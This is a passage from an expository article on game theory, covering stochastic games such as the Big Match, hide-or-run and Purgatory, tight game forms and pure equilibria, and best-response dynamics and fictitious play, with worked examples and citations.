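| 3 | 0.950 | 1.646 |
| 4 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.952 | 0.958 |
| 6 | 0.952 | 0.953 |

Both columns approach 20/21, or about 0.952. The first column's number for round t is also the value of the game if the father allows at most t guesses.

The method converges to the same number from any starting guess. If two tables differ by at most D in every cell, their values differ by at most D, because a mixture that guarantees her some amount in one table guarantees her at least that amount minus D in the other, and the same goes for his guarantees. Here, two guesses at v that differ by D produce tables that differ by at most 0.6D, because the son gets another go only 60 per cent of the time. So each round shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least 40 per cent.

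With v = 20/21, a wrong guess is worth 4/7 of an écu, and both players choose "even" with probability 1/9, compared with 1/5 in the original game. The son can use the same mixture at every guess. Suppose the father agreed to end the game after ten wrong guesses and pay the son 20/21 in compensation if he was still entitled to another guess. The mixture would then guarantee the son 20/21 on average at the tenth guess, and therefore at the ninth, and so on back to the first. The real game differs only in that nobody pays the compensation, which the son would collect at most 0.6 per cent of the time. Allowing more guesses before the compensation makes the difference as small as one likes.

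*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) goes through the proof for any finite number of states, using one table per state and updating all the values together in each round. Shapley assumed that, whatever the players do, the game has a chance of at least s of ending after every stage, where s is fixed and positive. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − s. The proof shows that each player has an optimal mixture for each state. Game theorists call such a strategy stationary because it depends only on the current state, not on past play or the date.

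Discounting has the same effect as a chance of stopping. With a discount factor of 0.6, players value a payoff one stage later at 60 per cent of the same payoff now, which gives the same table. In a game with a known last stage, the optimal mixtures may also depend on how many stages are left.

Without discounting, the method can fail. Suppose the father always lets the son guess again after a wrong guess. The table's off-diagonal entries are then v instead of 0.6v, and every number from 1 to 4 solves the equation. The true value is 1, because the father can pay no more than 1 by always holding an odd number, and the son can guarantee 1 by guessing "even" with any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. With v = 1, both of the son's pure actions also appear to guarantee him 1, but neither does. If he always guesses "odd", for example, his father can hold an even number forever and never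 pay. In the table, another go is worth 1, but the son never gets that 1 if he keeps guessing wrong.

### Taking turns

The need to randomise in these games comes from the players choosing simultaneously. If they move in turn and see every earlier move (a game of perfect information), only one of them has a choice at each state, so the table for that state has a single row or a single column. If it is her turn, she chooses the largest entry, which is a saddle point because it is the only entry in its row. If it is his turn, he chooses the smallest. Each state therefore has an optimal pure action, and Shapley's method never produces a mixture. Chance moves, such as the dice in backgammon, make no difference because they only change the continuation values.

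In the stage with entries 3, 2, 1 and 4, her payoff depends on the order of moves. If she moves first and he sees her action, she plays Top, he replies with Right, and she gets 2. If he moves first, he plays Left, she replies with Top, and she gets 3. If they choose simultaneously, she averages 2.5.

Chen, He and colleagues (2019), in *Does randomization matter in dynamic games?*, prove a stronger result about two-player zero-sum games with perfect information. They consider subgame-perfect equilibria, which remain equilibria from every position onwards, including positions that the players never reach. If the players randomise in such an equilibrium, replacing each mixture with any action in its support gives another subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same payoffs. This is because a player who mixes two moves must expect the same payoff from both. In a zero-sum game, her opponent must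 too, so neither player cares which one she chooses, and no earlier decision changes.

The second step fails if the players' interests aren't opposed, because a move that makes no difference to the player who chooses it can still matter to someone else. Chen and colleagues give an example with three players who move one after another. If they use only pure strategies, the first player gets at most 1 in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium for all three to toss fair coins, which gives the first player an average of 1.5. Pure play is still possible in that game, but it rules out some results that mixing allows.

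### Threats about the future

When interests are only partly opposed, the players can also create differences between continuation values by making their later play depend on what happens now. This can make a pure action safe even though the stage game is cyclic and never changes.

Consider again the game in which the row player gains by announcing Top:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
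| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |

If they play it once, both mix evenly, and she averages 1.5 while he averages 0.5. Both would do better with Top and Right if she could resist switching to Bottom.

Suppose they play this game over and over with no known last round. They agree to play Top and Right every time, and to switch permanently to the even mixtures if either of them ever does anything else. He has no reason to break the agreement, since 1 is the most he can get in any round. If she switches to Bottom, she gains 1 in that round and loses 0.5 on average in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth 0.5δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least as large as her gain if δ is 2/3 or more. If δ is the chance of another round, the game must last at least three rounds on average for the agreement to hold.

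The effect is visible in the table for a single stage. At a discount factor of 3/4, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 4 in total. Keeping the agreement is therefore worth 8 to her and 4 to him, and the even mixtures are worth 6 and 2. Adding three quarters of the appropriate total to each cell gives:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 5.5, 1.5 | 8, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 4.5, 2.5 | 7.5, 1.5 |

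Top is now better for her whatever he does, and his best response to Top is Right, so the best responses no longer form a cycle. But at a discount factor of 1/2, she would get 4 from Top against Right and 4.5 from Bottom, so the agreement would not hold.

Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* proves that checking single stages like this is enough. The game can be described with two states, "nobody has broken the agreement" and "somebody has". If the planned actions in each state are an equilibrium of that state's table, and earn the values used to build it, then the whole plan is an equilibrium. The threat is also credible, because the even mixtures are best responses to each other in every round, so neither player gains by refusing to carry it out once the agreement has broken down.

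He also proves that every finite discounted game of this kind has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, including games whose payoffs don't add up to zero. But a repeated game has only one state unless the players distinguish situations by past play. If they ignore the past, every cell has the same continuation value, so the only stationary equilibrium here is for both players to mix evenly. The pure plan works only because the players remember whether anyone has broken the agreement.

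It also needs an uncertain or endless future. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they have to mix in it, whatever happened before. Round 99 then has the same continuation values in every cell, so they have to mix there too, and the agreement unravels back to the first round. (A player could try to prevent this by threatening to play badly on purpose, but he would have no reason to go through with it.)

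In repeated matching pennies, the threat of future punishment can't sustain pure play, even if the game never ends. Each player can average 0 from any point onwards by tossing a fair coin every round, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither can be rewarded for cooperating or punished for deviating. Suppose he wins when the coins differ. If she planned to show Head for certain in some round, he could make an expected profit by showing Tail in that round and tossing a fair coin in all the others.

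### The Big Match

With discounting, zero-sum players need to know only the current state. This changes if they care about their average payoff over a very long game. The standard example is the Big Match, which Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, describe it as a guessing game. At each stage she hides one or two pebbles in her hand and he guesses how many. She scores 1 if he is wrong and 0 if he is right. (In their version she loses a point if he is right, which changes only the scale.) As soon as she hides one pebble, both players must repeat that stage's choices forever:

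| | He guesses two | He guesses one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She hides one** | 1 at every stage from now on | 0 at every stage from now on |
| **She hides two** | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

He can hold her average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin each time. The question is whether she can guarantee that much.

She can guarantee 1/2 if she knows how long the game will last. With n stages left, she hides one pebble with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/2 in the last stage, as in matching pennies. If instead the game has a fixed probability λ of ending after each stage, *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) gives her optimal probability as λ/(1 + λ), which also guarantees 1/2. In both cases she hides one pebble less often as the expected length of the game grows. In the limit she would hide two pebbles every time, but then he could guess two every time and she would never score.

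Suppose she doesn't know how long the game is and wants a strategy that does well in every sufficiently long game. If she hides one pebble with the same positive probability at each stage, he can always guess one. Sooner or later she hides one pebble and gets 0 from then on. Letting the probability depend on the stage number doesn't help. If she is certain to hide one pebble eventually, he can again guess one every time. If she isn't, there is a stage after which she is very unlikely ever to do it, so he can guess one until that stage and two afterwards. In either case her long-run average is close to 0, and any strategy guarantees her at least 0.

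David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a way out in 1968, which was to let her probabilities depend on his past guesses. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives their strategy with a short proof. She picks a whole number M at the start and keeps track of m, the number of stages she has won so far minus the number she has lost. At each stage, she hides one pebble with probability

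1/(m + M + 1)².

If M = 9, she begins by hiding one pebble with probability 1/100. This probability falls to 1/400 if she gets ten points ahead, rises to 1/25 if she falls five points behind, and reaches 1 at nine points behind. When she is behind, he has mostly been guessing two, which earns him a point now but exposes him to losing forever, so that is when she should risk hiding one. When she is ahead, he has mostly been guessing one, and she does better to wait.

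To see why the formula contains a square, give her a score of 1 if the game freezes in her favour, 0 if it freezes against her, and 1/2 while it is still open. The claim is that her expected score at any later stage is at least M/(2(M + 1)), whatever he does. Suppose this holds for strategies with a stage fewer to go. If he guesses two first, she wins for good with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise she is in the same position as a player who started with M − 1. Her expected score is then at least

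1/(M + 1)² + (1 − 1/(M + 1)²) × (M − 1)/(2M) = M/(2(M + 1)).

If he guesses one first, she loses for good with probability 1/(M + 1)², and otherwise she is in the position of a player who started with M + 1. Her expected score is at least

(1 − 1/(M + 1)²) × (M + 1)/(2(M + 2)) = M/(2(M + 1)).

The two results are equal, so neither guess lets him hold her below the guarantee. While the game is open, she can never be more than M points behind, and the effect on her average shrinks as the game goes on. Over n stages she averages at least M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2n). With M = 9, that is about 0.446 over a thousand stages. By choosing a larger M, she can get as close to 1/2 as she likes, although it takes longer.

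She doesn't need to remember the whole history to do this. According to Hansen and colleagues, a strategy that uses only a clock (the stage number) or only a finite memory is worthless, but a clock and two memory states are enough to come as close to 1/2 as she wants. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that a finite memory is not enough in the Big Match, even with a clock, if it is public, meaning that he can see what she remembers.

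The Big Match is difficult because one player has an action that can't be undone. Vrieze's *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies* shows that stationary strategies are enough for long-run averages if the players always end up moving among the same set of states, whatever stationary strategies they use. The limit of the optimal mixtures as discounting weakens is then optimal for the long-run average. Gillette had already shown that stationary strategies are enough when the players move in turn.

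*Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) extended Blackwell and Ferguson's idea to every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions. In the version of their proof that Renault presents, the player acts at each stage as if future payoffs were discounted at a rate that she keeps adjusting. She lowers the rate after good payoffs, which makes her play more patiently, and raises it after bad ones. In the Big Match, a higher rate means hiding one pebble more often, so she again takes the risk when she is behind. The value that both players can approach in this way is the limit of the discounted values as the discount rate goes to zero.

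## What do the rules of a stage reveal before the payoffs are known?

The tests so far require knowing the payoffs. At one stage of a longer game, the payoffs include continuation values, which nobody knows before solving the rest of the game. But the players know the rules of the stage from the start, and sometimes the rules alone guarantee a pure equilibrium.

A game form is the table of outcomes that the players' actions produce, before anyone attaches payoffs to them. Suppose two people have to choose one of three films, x, y and z, and each secretly vetoes one. If they veto different films, they see the third. If they veto the same film, a fixed rule picks one of the other two:

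| | He vetoes y | He vetoes z | He vetoes x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **She vetoes y** | x | x | z |
| **She vetoes z** | x | y | y |
| **She vetoes x** | z | y | z |

The table comes from Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, and the films are only an illustration. Suppose each film is a win for one player and a loss for the other. If two of the films are wins for her, she can veto the third and win whatever he does. If only one is a win for her, he can veto it. So one player always has a winning action, and neither has to randomise.

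Now change two cells. If both players veto z, they see z, and if both veto x, they see y:

| | He vetoes y | He vetoes z | He vetoes x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **She vetoes y** | x | x | z |
| **She vetoes z** | x | z | y |
| **She vetoes x** | z | y | y |

This table comes from the same paper. If she wins only when they see z, neither player has an action that guarantees a win, because every row and every column contains exactly one z. Both have to mix, and she wins one time in three.

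### Tight forms

A reply plan names one reply to each of the opponent's actions, as if the player could see that action first. His reply plan picks one cell in each row, and hers picks one cell in each column. A form is tight if every reply plan of his shares at least one outcome with every reply plan of hers. The second film table isn't tight, because he has a plan that leads only to x or y and she has a plan that always leads to z.

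For a form with two players and finitely many actions, the following four properties are equivalent:

- The form is tight.
- Every win-lose game on the form has a pure equilibrium.
- Every zero-sum game on the form has a pure equilibrium.
- Every game on the form has a pure equilibrium, whatever the payoffs.

According to Gurvich and Naumova's *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (2023), Jack Edmonds and D. R. Fulkerson showed in 1970 that the first three are equivalent, and Gurvich added the fourth in 1975. He also showed that the result doesn't extend to three players, where some tight forms have no pure equilibrium for some payoffs and some forms that aren't tight always have one.

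Part of the proof shows why a form that isn't tight contains matching pennies under some assignment of wins and losses. In such a form, he and she have reply plans with no outcome in common. If every outcome in her plan is a win for her and every outcome in his plan is a win for him, she has a winning reply to each of his actions and he has one to each of hers, so no cell is an equilibrium. By Shapley's two-by-two theorem, this game contains a two-by-two game without a saddle point. Since every entry is a win or a loss, she must win on one diagonal of the small game and lose on the other, which is matching pennies. In the second film table, the small game consists of her vetoes of y and z and his vetoes of z and x.

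The reverse has an equally short proof for zero-sum games. If a zero-sum game has no saddle point, the most the row player can guarantee with a pure action is less than the least the column player can hold her to with one. He can answer every row with a column that gives her at most the smaller number, and she can answer every column with a row that gives her at least the larger number. These two reply plans have no outcome in common, so the game form isn't tight.

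### Why opposed interests don't matter

Tightness also guarantees a pure equilibrium in games whose payoffs aren't opposed, which is more surprising because Shapley's two-by-two theorem doesn't extend to them. Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games*, give a short proof that also shows how to find an equilibrium.

Suppose neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. We can break ties arbitrarily, because an equilibrium of the game without ties is also an equilibrium of the original. To compare the safety of two rows, the row player ignores the outcomes that appear in both and finds the one she likes least among the rest. The row that contains it is less safe. Suppose she plays her safest row, let S be its set of outcomes, and let w be the column player's favourite outcome in S.

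The claim is that he has a column that contains w, no other outcome from S, and nothing that she prefers to w. If he plays it, the result must be w, his favourite outcome in her row and her favourite in his column. Neither gains by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium.

Suppose he has no such column. Let T contain every outcome in S except w, plus every outcome she prefers to w. Her row and any column have an outcome in common, and if that outcome is only w, the column must also contain something she prefers to w. Every column therefore contains something from T. Now let her win exactly when the outcome is in T. He has no winning column, and the form is tight, so she has a winning row. That row doesn't contain w, and any outcome in it that isn't in S is better for her than w. It is therefore safer than her safest row, which is a contradiction.

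In the first film table, suppose she ranks the films x, y, z from best to worst and he ranks them y, x, z. The safest action for each is to veto z, but if both do, they see y, and she would gain by vetoing y instead to see x. If she vetoes z and he vetoes x, they also see y, and this is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching. The same reasoning from his side gives another equilibrium, in which he vetoes z, she vetoes y, and they see x. She can find her safest action without knowing his preferences, but it is part of an equilibrium only if he chooses the right reply.

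A tight form can contain matching pennies, as another table from Bordais and colleagues shows:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | x | y | z |
| **Centre** | y | x | z |
| **Bottom** | z | z | z |

The top-left corner has the pattern of matching pennies, but either player can force the outcome z. Whoever wins under z therefore has a winning action, so the form is tight.

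The guaranteed pure equilibrium may be a bad one. Suppose x is worth 2 to her and 1 to him, y is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, and z is worth nothing to either. The only pure equilibrium is Bottom and Right, where both get 0. Neither can gain by switching alone, because every cell in the bottom row and the right column is z. In a mixed equilibrium, she tosses a coin to choose between Top and Centre, he does the same with Left and Middle, and both average 1.5. Gurvich and Naumova describe the same problem in a similar form and call it a price of stability.

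If two players take turns and see every earlier move, the table with one player's complete plans as rows and the other's as columns is a tight form. But some tight forms do not arise this way. Bordais and colleagues prove that no turn-taking game offers the players the same sets of outcomes as the table with the matching pennies corner. Gurvich and Naumova's examples of tight forms include voting by veto and a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a square.

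A small form is easy to check by hand, since three outcomes can be divided between the players in only eight ways, but the number of divisions doubles with each extra outcome. One known method is much faster than trying them all. Gurvich and Naumova list as an open problem whether any method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the table.

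### Tight forms in longer games

Bordais and colleagues apply this to games that move between states. At each state the players face a form whose outcomes are the possible next states, or chance moves that lead to them. Each step produces a label, and a rule divides the infinite sequences of labels into wins for her and wins for him. For example, she might win if the label "goal" ever appears. (They use the word "determined" for tight forms.)

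If the form at every state is tight and there are no chance moves, one player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. This holds for every winning rule in the Borel class, which includes practically any rule that someone would write down. If chance moves are added, both players still have deterministic optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, provided the game has finitely many states and actions and a parity rule. Under a parity rule the labels are numbers, and one player wins if the largest number that appears infinitely often is even, while the other wins if it is odd. The goal of reaching a target state can be expressed as a parity rule.

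The proof compares the game with a version in which she moves first at each state and he sees her action before he replies. Seeing her action usually helps him, but not if the form is tight. Let R be the set of outcomes his replies can lead to in that version. Since he can answer each of her actions with an outcome in R, she has no action that avoids R. Because the form is tight, he then has a single action that leads to R whatever she does. He can play it without seeing her action, and any outcome that results could also have occurred when he saw it. In the first film table, he might plan to reply so that they see x if she vetoes y or z, and y if she vetoes x. He can also make sure they see x or y by vetoing z, whatever she vetoes.

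The equivalence theorem gives a similar result for the discounted zero-sum games in the previous section. Here, two cells count as the same outcome only if they have the same payoff and lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. If the form at every state is tight, adding continuation values to a stage gives a zero-sum game on a tight form, which has a saddle point. Neither player then has to mix at any stage that Shapley's method produces.

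A single form that isn't tight can leave both players without a deterministic winning strategy. Bordais and colleagues show that for any such form, and any winning rule under which both players sometimes win, there is a game where this happens and every other form is tight. To build such a game, we divide the outcomes between the players so that neither has a winning action. We then make each outcome lead, with no further choices, to a sequence of labels that wins for the player it was assigned to.

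A particular game may still have a saddle point even if its form isn't tight. The previous section showed that matching pennies, which isn't tight, has one if losing in one cell leads to a valuable enough state.

### A stage with no best mixture

In a single zero-sum game with finitely many actions, each player has an optimal mixture. This can fail in a longer game, even one with very few states. The standard example is hide-or-run, which P. R. Kumar and T. H. Shiau introduced in 1981. She is hiding behind a bush and wants to get home without being hit by a snowball. He has only one snowball. At each step she hides or runs, and he waits or throws:

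| | He waits | He throws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **She hides** | same situation again | she gets home |
| **She runs** | she gets home | he hits her |

If she hides while he throws, he has no snowball left and she can walk home. She wins if she gets home, and he wins if he hits her or she stays behind the bush forever.

Suppose she runs with probability ε at each step. If he never throws, she is certain to run sooner or later, and she gets home. If he throws at some step while she is still behind the bush, she is running at that moment with probability ε, whatever happened before. So he hits her with probability at most ε, and she wins with probability at least 1 − ε. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, calculate her exact chance when he throws with a fixed probability x at each step:

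1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

His best choice is to throw at once (x = 1), and she then wins with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, she wins 90 per cent of the time when he throws at once and about 95 per cent when x is 0.1, so he does worse by waiting.

She can make ε as small as she likes, so the value of the game is 1. But no strategy guarantees her a win with probability 1. If she never runs while he waits, he can keep her from winning by waiting forever. Otherwise, there is a first step at which she runs with positive probability if he has waited until then. He can wait until that step and throw, which hits her with positive probability. So for any mixture she chooses, another guarantees her a higher probability of winning.

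He can keep her chance of winning below 1 without knowing her strategy. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) describes a single strategy that does this. Before the game starts, he tosses a coin to decide whether he will never throw or will throw with probability 1/2 at each step. If she stays behind the bush forever, he wins half the time. If there is any chance that she will run at some step, there is also a chance that he throws at the same moment. He has to keep the result of the first toss secret, because she could win with probability 1 if she knew it.

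If she always hides, he can wait forever and she never gets home. The table for a single stage doesn't show this problem. Staying in the same situation has a continuation value of 1, so the entries are 1 and 1 for hiding and 1 and 0 for running, which makes hiding look like a safe pure action. The son who always guessed "odd" in the undiscounted version of Les Étrennes had the same problem.

She would have an optimal strategy if a hit only sent her back to the bush and he got the snowball back. Running while he throws would then lead back to the same situation, so the stage would have the same form as matching pennies. She would still have to randomise, but by tossing a fair coin at each step she would have an even chance of getting home each time, whatever he did, and would be certain to get there eventually.

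### Which forms guarantee an optimal strategy?

In *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, also from 2021, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux find exactly which forms always give her an optimal strategy when she aims to reach a target. They test each form in a game with a target, a dead end, and one state where the players choose. Each outcome either returns the players to that state or ends the game with a fixed chance of reaching the target. A form passes if she has an optimal strategy however these consequences are assigned to the outcomes.

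To check one assignment, they set the payoff of every outcome that returns to the state to the value of the game, then find her optimal mixtures in the resulting table. If the value is positive, at least one of these mixtures must have some chance of ending the game against each of his best replies. In hide-or-run, her only optimal mixture is to always hide, which never ends the game if he waits, so the form fails. In the version with the harmless snowball, every entry is 1, and her choosing each action with equal probability meets the condition. The form of matching pennies also passes for the other assignments.

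They prove that if every form in a finite game passes, she has a strategy that is optimal from every state and depends only on the current one. If a form fails, she has no optimal strategy in its test game. Every tight form passes, and so do some others, such as matching pennies. A computer can decide whether a given form passes.

The test concerns the player who wants to reach the target, because her opponent always has an optimal strategy in a finite game. If some forms fail the test, she may still have optimal strategies from some of the states, and then a single strategy that depends only on the current state is optimal from all of those states. These results require a finite number of states. According to Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, she may have no optimal strategy in an infinite game even if the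 players take turns.

### Purgatory

When there is no best mixture, she can still choose one that guarantees her nearly the value of the game. In hide-or-run, running one time in a hundred guarantees her a 99 per cent chance of winning. In other games the probabilities have to be far smaller. The best-known example is Purgatory, which Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen introduced in *Winning Concurrent Reachability Games Requires Doubly-Exponential Patience* (2009).

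*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) describes the game as a series of escape attempts. In each round a guard hides a number and a prisoner guesses it. She escapes if she guesses correctly N times in a row. If she guesses too high, she loses the game, and if she guesses too low, she goes back to the first round. If she never escapes, the guard wins.

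With the numbers 1 and 2 and a single round, the game is equivalent to hide-or-run. Guessing 1 corresponds to hiding, because the guesser can never lose the game that way, and guessing 2 corresponds to running. For the other player, hiding the number 1 corresponds to throwing, and hiding the number 2 corresponds to waiting.

With three rounds, she guesses 2 with probability a in the first, b in the second and c in the third. She wants to keep the odds of losing rather than escaping at about ε to 1, where ε is small.

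- Suppose the guard hides 2 in the first two rounds and 1 in the third. She can lose only in the third round, and the odds there are about c to 1. So c can be at most about ε.
- Suppose he hides 2, then 1, then 2. When she reaches the second round, she loses with probability b and escapes with probability about c. So b can be at most about ε × c, which is ε².
- Suppose he hides 1, then 2, then 2. She loses with probability a in each attempt and escapes with probability about b × c. So a can be at most about ε × b × c, which is ε⁴.

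None of the three probabilities can be zero, because the guard could then hide 2 in that round forever and she would never get past it. With a fourth round in front, the new probability would have to be about ε⁸. In a game with N rounds, the smallest probability is about ε to the power 2^(N − 1), which is called "doubly exponentially small" because the exponent itself grows exponentially. If ε is 1/10, the number of decimal places doubles with each extra round.

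Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen prove this for strategies that depend only on the current round. To come within ε of the value, where ε is less than 1/2, such a strategy must use a positive probability below (ε²/(1 − ε)) to the power 2^(N − 2). Even a strategy that guarantees a chance of only 2^(−N/2), about one in a thousand with 20 rounds, needs doubly exponentially small probabilities.

In Purgatory only the prisoner has this difficulty. The value is 1, so no strategy guarantees the guard anything, and all his strategies are equally good by that standard. Chatterjee and colleagues designed a version, the Purgatory Duel, in which a fair coin decides before each attempt who is the prisoner and who is the guard. Both players then need doubly exponentially small probabilities. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that such probabilities are enough in every finite game where one player tries to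 reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. In discounted games, singly exponentially small probabilities are enough.

### Carrying out the mixture

In Purgatory with seven rounds and two numbers, if she follows the pattern above with ε = 1/10, she guesses 2 with probability 10⁻⁶⁴ in the first round, 10⁻³² in the second, and so on up to 1/10 in the last. This guarantees her an 89 per cent chance of escaping.

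She can easily draw an event with probability 10⁻⁶⁴. She tosses a coin until it shows tails and guesses 2 only if the first 213 tosses are all heads, which takes two tosses on average. But she has to get the probability right. If a computer rounds it to zero, the guard can hide 2 in the first round every time, and she never escapes. If she uses 10⁻³⁰ instead, the guard can hide 1 in the first round and 2 in the other six. In each attempt she then loses with probability 10⁻³⁰ and escapes with probability 10⁻⁶³, so she is almost certain to lose. In hide-or-run, by comparison, doubling the probability of running only doubles the risk of being hit.

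The strategy also takes far too long. If the guard always hides 2 in the first round, she needs about 10⁶⁴ attempts on average just to get past that round. At a billion attempts a second, that would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

She can't get round this by using a cleverer strategy that remembers past rounds. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, ran a computer program on the seven-round game. It starts with even mixtures, works out the guard's best reply, and uses the resulting chances of escape as continuation values to improve her mixtures. Here are some of the chances of escape that it found:

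| Rounds of improvement | Guaranteed chance of escape |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.102 |
| 100,000 | 0.165 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.223 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

After 100 million rounds, the computer's ordinary arithmetic was no longer precise enough to represent the mixtures. According to the paper, a chance above 0.9 requires roughly 64 decimal digits of precision.

The paper shows that the program's figure after t rounds of improvement is also an upper bound on the value of the game in which she must escape within t guesses to win. So no strategy, with or without memory, can guarantee her more than a 24.8 per cent chance of escaping within 100 million guesses, although the value of the game without a time limit is 1.

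## Do players who keep answering each other's choices reach the mixed equilibrium?

Players could try to reach an equilibrium by responding to each other's choices instead of calculating it. Suppose the father and son play Les Étrennes every day and take turns switching to the best response to the other's last choice. They start with an even number and the guess "even", and the son wins four écus. The father changes to an odd number, and the son wins nothing. The son changes to "odd" and wins one écu. The father changes back to an even number, and the son wins nothing again. The son then returns to "even".

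Each of the four pairs comes up a quarter of the time, so both players choose "even" half the time instead of the one fifth required in equilibrium. The son averages 5/4 of an écu, well above the value of 4/5, so the father does worse than he would in equilibrium. Raising the top prize from four écus to four hundred wouldn't change the cycle, because each player's reply to a known action depends only on which payoff is larger.

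Game theorists call this process best-response dynamics. If every action has a unique best response, a player answering a known action never has a reason to randomize, so play ends at a pure equilibrium or in a cycle, never at a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player in the cycle plays heads half the time, which matches the mixed equilibrium only because the stakes are equal.

### How common are the cycles?

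Karelas and colleagues study games with n actions for each player and payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. A random zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium with probability

(n!)² / (2n − 1)!

The probability of a saddle point is 2/3 when each player has two actions, 30 per cent with three, 4 per cent with five and about 0.01 per cent with ten. A. J. Goldman found the general formula, (n!)²/(2n − 1)!, in 1957. A saddle point must be lower than the n − 1 other entries in its row and higher than the n − 1 other entries in its column. These 2n − 1 entries can rank in (2n − 1)! equally likely orders. In ((n − 1)!)² of them, the column's other entries are all below the chosen one and the row's other entries are all above it. A game without ties has at most one saddle point, so multiplying the resulting probability by the n² cells gives the formula.

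If the two players' payoffs are independent, pure equilibria are much more common. A cell is an equilibrium if it holds the row player's highest payoff in its column and the column player's highest payoff in its row. With n actions each, both conditions hold with probability 1/n², so the n² cells contain one equilibrium on average, whatever n is. In a large game the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of having none is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. With two actions each, the chance is only 12.5 per cent, because two of the 16 equally likely combinations of best responses are cyclic.

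We can count longer cycles the same way. Suppose each player uses ℓ different actions in a cycle. There are n(n − 1)…(n − ℓ + 1) ways for each player to choose and order ℓ of their n actions, and each cycle appears ℓ times among the pairs of orders because it can start at any of its ℓ steps. A given cycle requires 2ℓ specific best responses, each with probability 1/n, so the average number of such cycles is close to 1/ℓ when n is large. A large game therefore has on average about half a cycle with two actions per player and a third of a cycle with three.

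Karelas and colleagues find about ½ ln n loops in total, counting pure equilibria as the shortest loops. The longest typically uses on the order of √n actions for each player, or roughly a hundred when each player has ten thousand.

Large zero-sum games have the same average numbers of longer cycles as games with independent payoffs. If both players always receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential, so the only loops are pure equilibria, and there are about n/2 of them on average.

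Players may not find a pure equilibrium even when one exists. Wiese and Heinrich (2021), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, show that the share of random games in which best-response play settles on a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the number of players or actions grows. Karelas and colleagues cite a proof by Ben Amiet and co-authors that, in random games with independent payoffs, players who accept any improvement very probably reach a pure equilibrium if there is one, while players who insist on the best reply do not.

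In rock-paper-scissors with Bomb, the best replies to Rock, Paper and Scissors never lead to Bomb, but a player who is losing with Rock against Paper can also improve by switching to Bomb. The other player can then improve only by switching to Bomb as well, which brings them to the pure equilibrium.

### Answering past frequencies

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, a rule that takes more of the past into account. Each player best responds to the frequencies of the other's past choices, as if the other will keep choosing with those frequencies. Brown meant it as a way to compute the solution of a game.

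Here is how it goes in matching pennies if both players start with Head and an indifferent player repeats the previous choice:

| Rounds | She shows | He shows | Her share of Heads so far | His share of Heads so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Head | Head | 100% | 100% |
| 2–3 | Head | Tail | 100% | 33% |
| 4–7 | Tail | Tail | 43% | 14% |
| 8–13 | Tail | Head | 23% | 54% |
| 14–21 | Head | Head | 52% | 71% |
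| 22–31 | Head | Tail | 68% | 48% |
| 32–43 | Tail | Tail | 49% | 35% |

After round 1, each player has seen only Head, so she shows Head again to match him and he switches to Tail to differ from her. After round 2, he has shown each side once, so she is indifferent and stays with Head. After round 3, he has shown Tail more often than Head, so she switches to Tail. He keeps showing Tail until she has shown Tail more often than Head, which happens at the end of round 7.

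The pairs come up in the same order as when the players take turns, but each run lasts two rounds longer than the one before. The shares of Heads swing around one half by less and less, and near round 10,000 they swing by only about one percentage point.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that this happens in every zero-sum game. Moon (2026) states in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that wherever the players start and however they break ties, the distance between their frequencies and the set of equilibria goes to zero. Exploitability measures their progress. If the players in the table used their frequencies after round 43 as mixtures, hers would have an exploitability of 1/43 of a dollar and his 13/43, for a total of about 33 cents. Robinson's theorem implies that this total goes to zero.

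The theorem also covers cyclic two-by-two games whose payoffs don't add up to zero. Fictitious play depends only on which action is best against each mixture, which the four payoff differences determine. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which of his actions is best, and in a cyclic two-by-two game some multiplier always makes the payoff differences match those of a zero-sum game. In Nash's first example the multiplier is 17/16. The frequencies in fictitious play therefore converge to the equilibrium in all these games, including Les Étrennes, where taking turns gave one half instead of one fifth.

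### Balanced frequencies and predictable rounds

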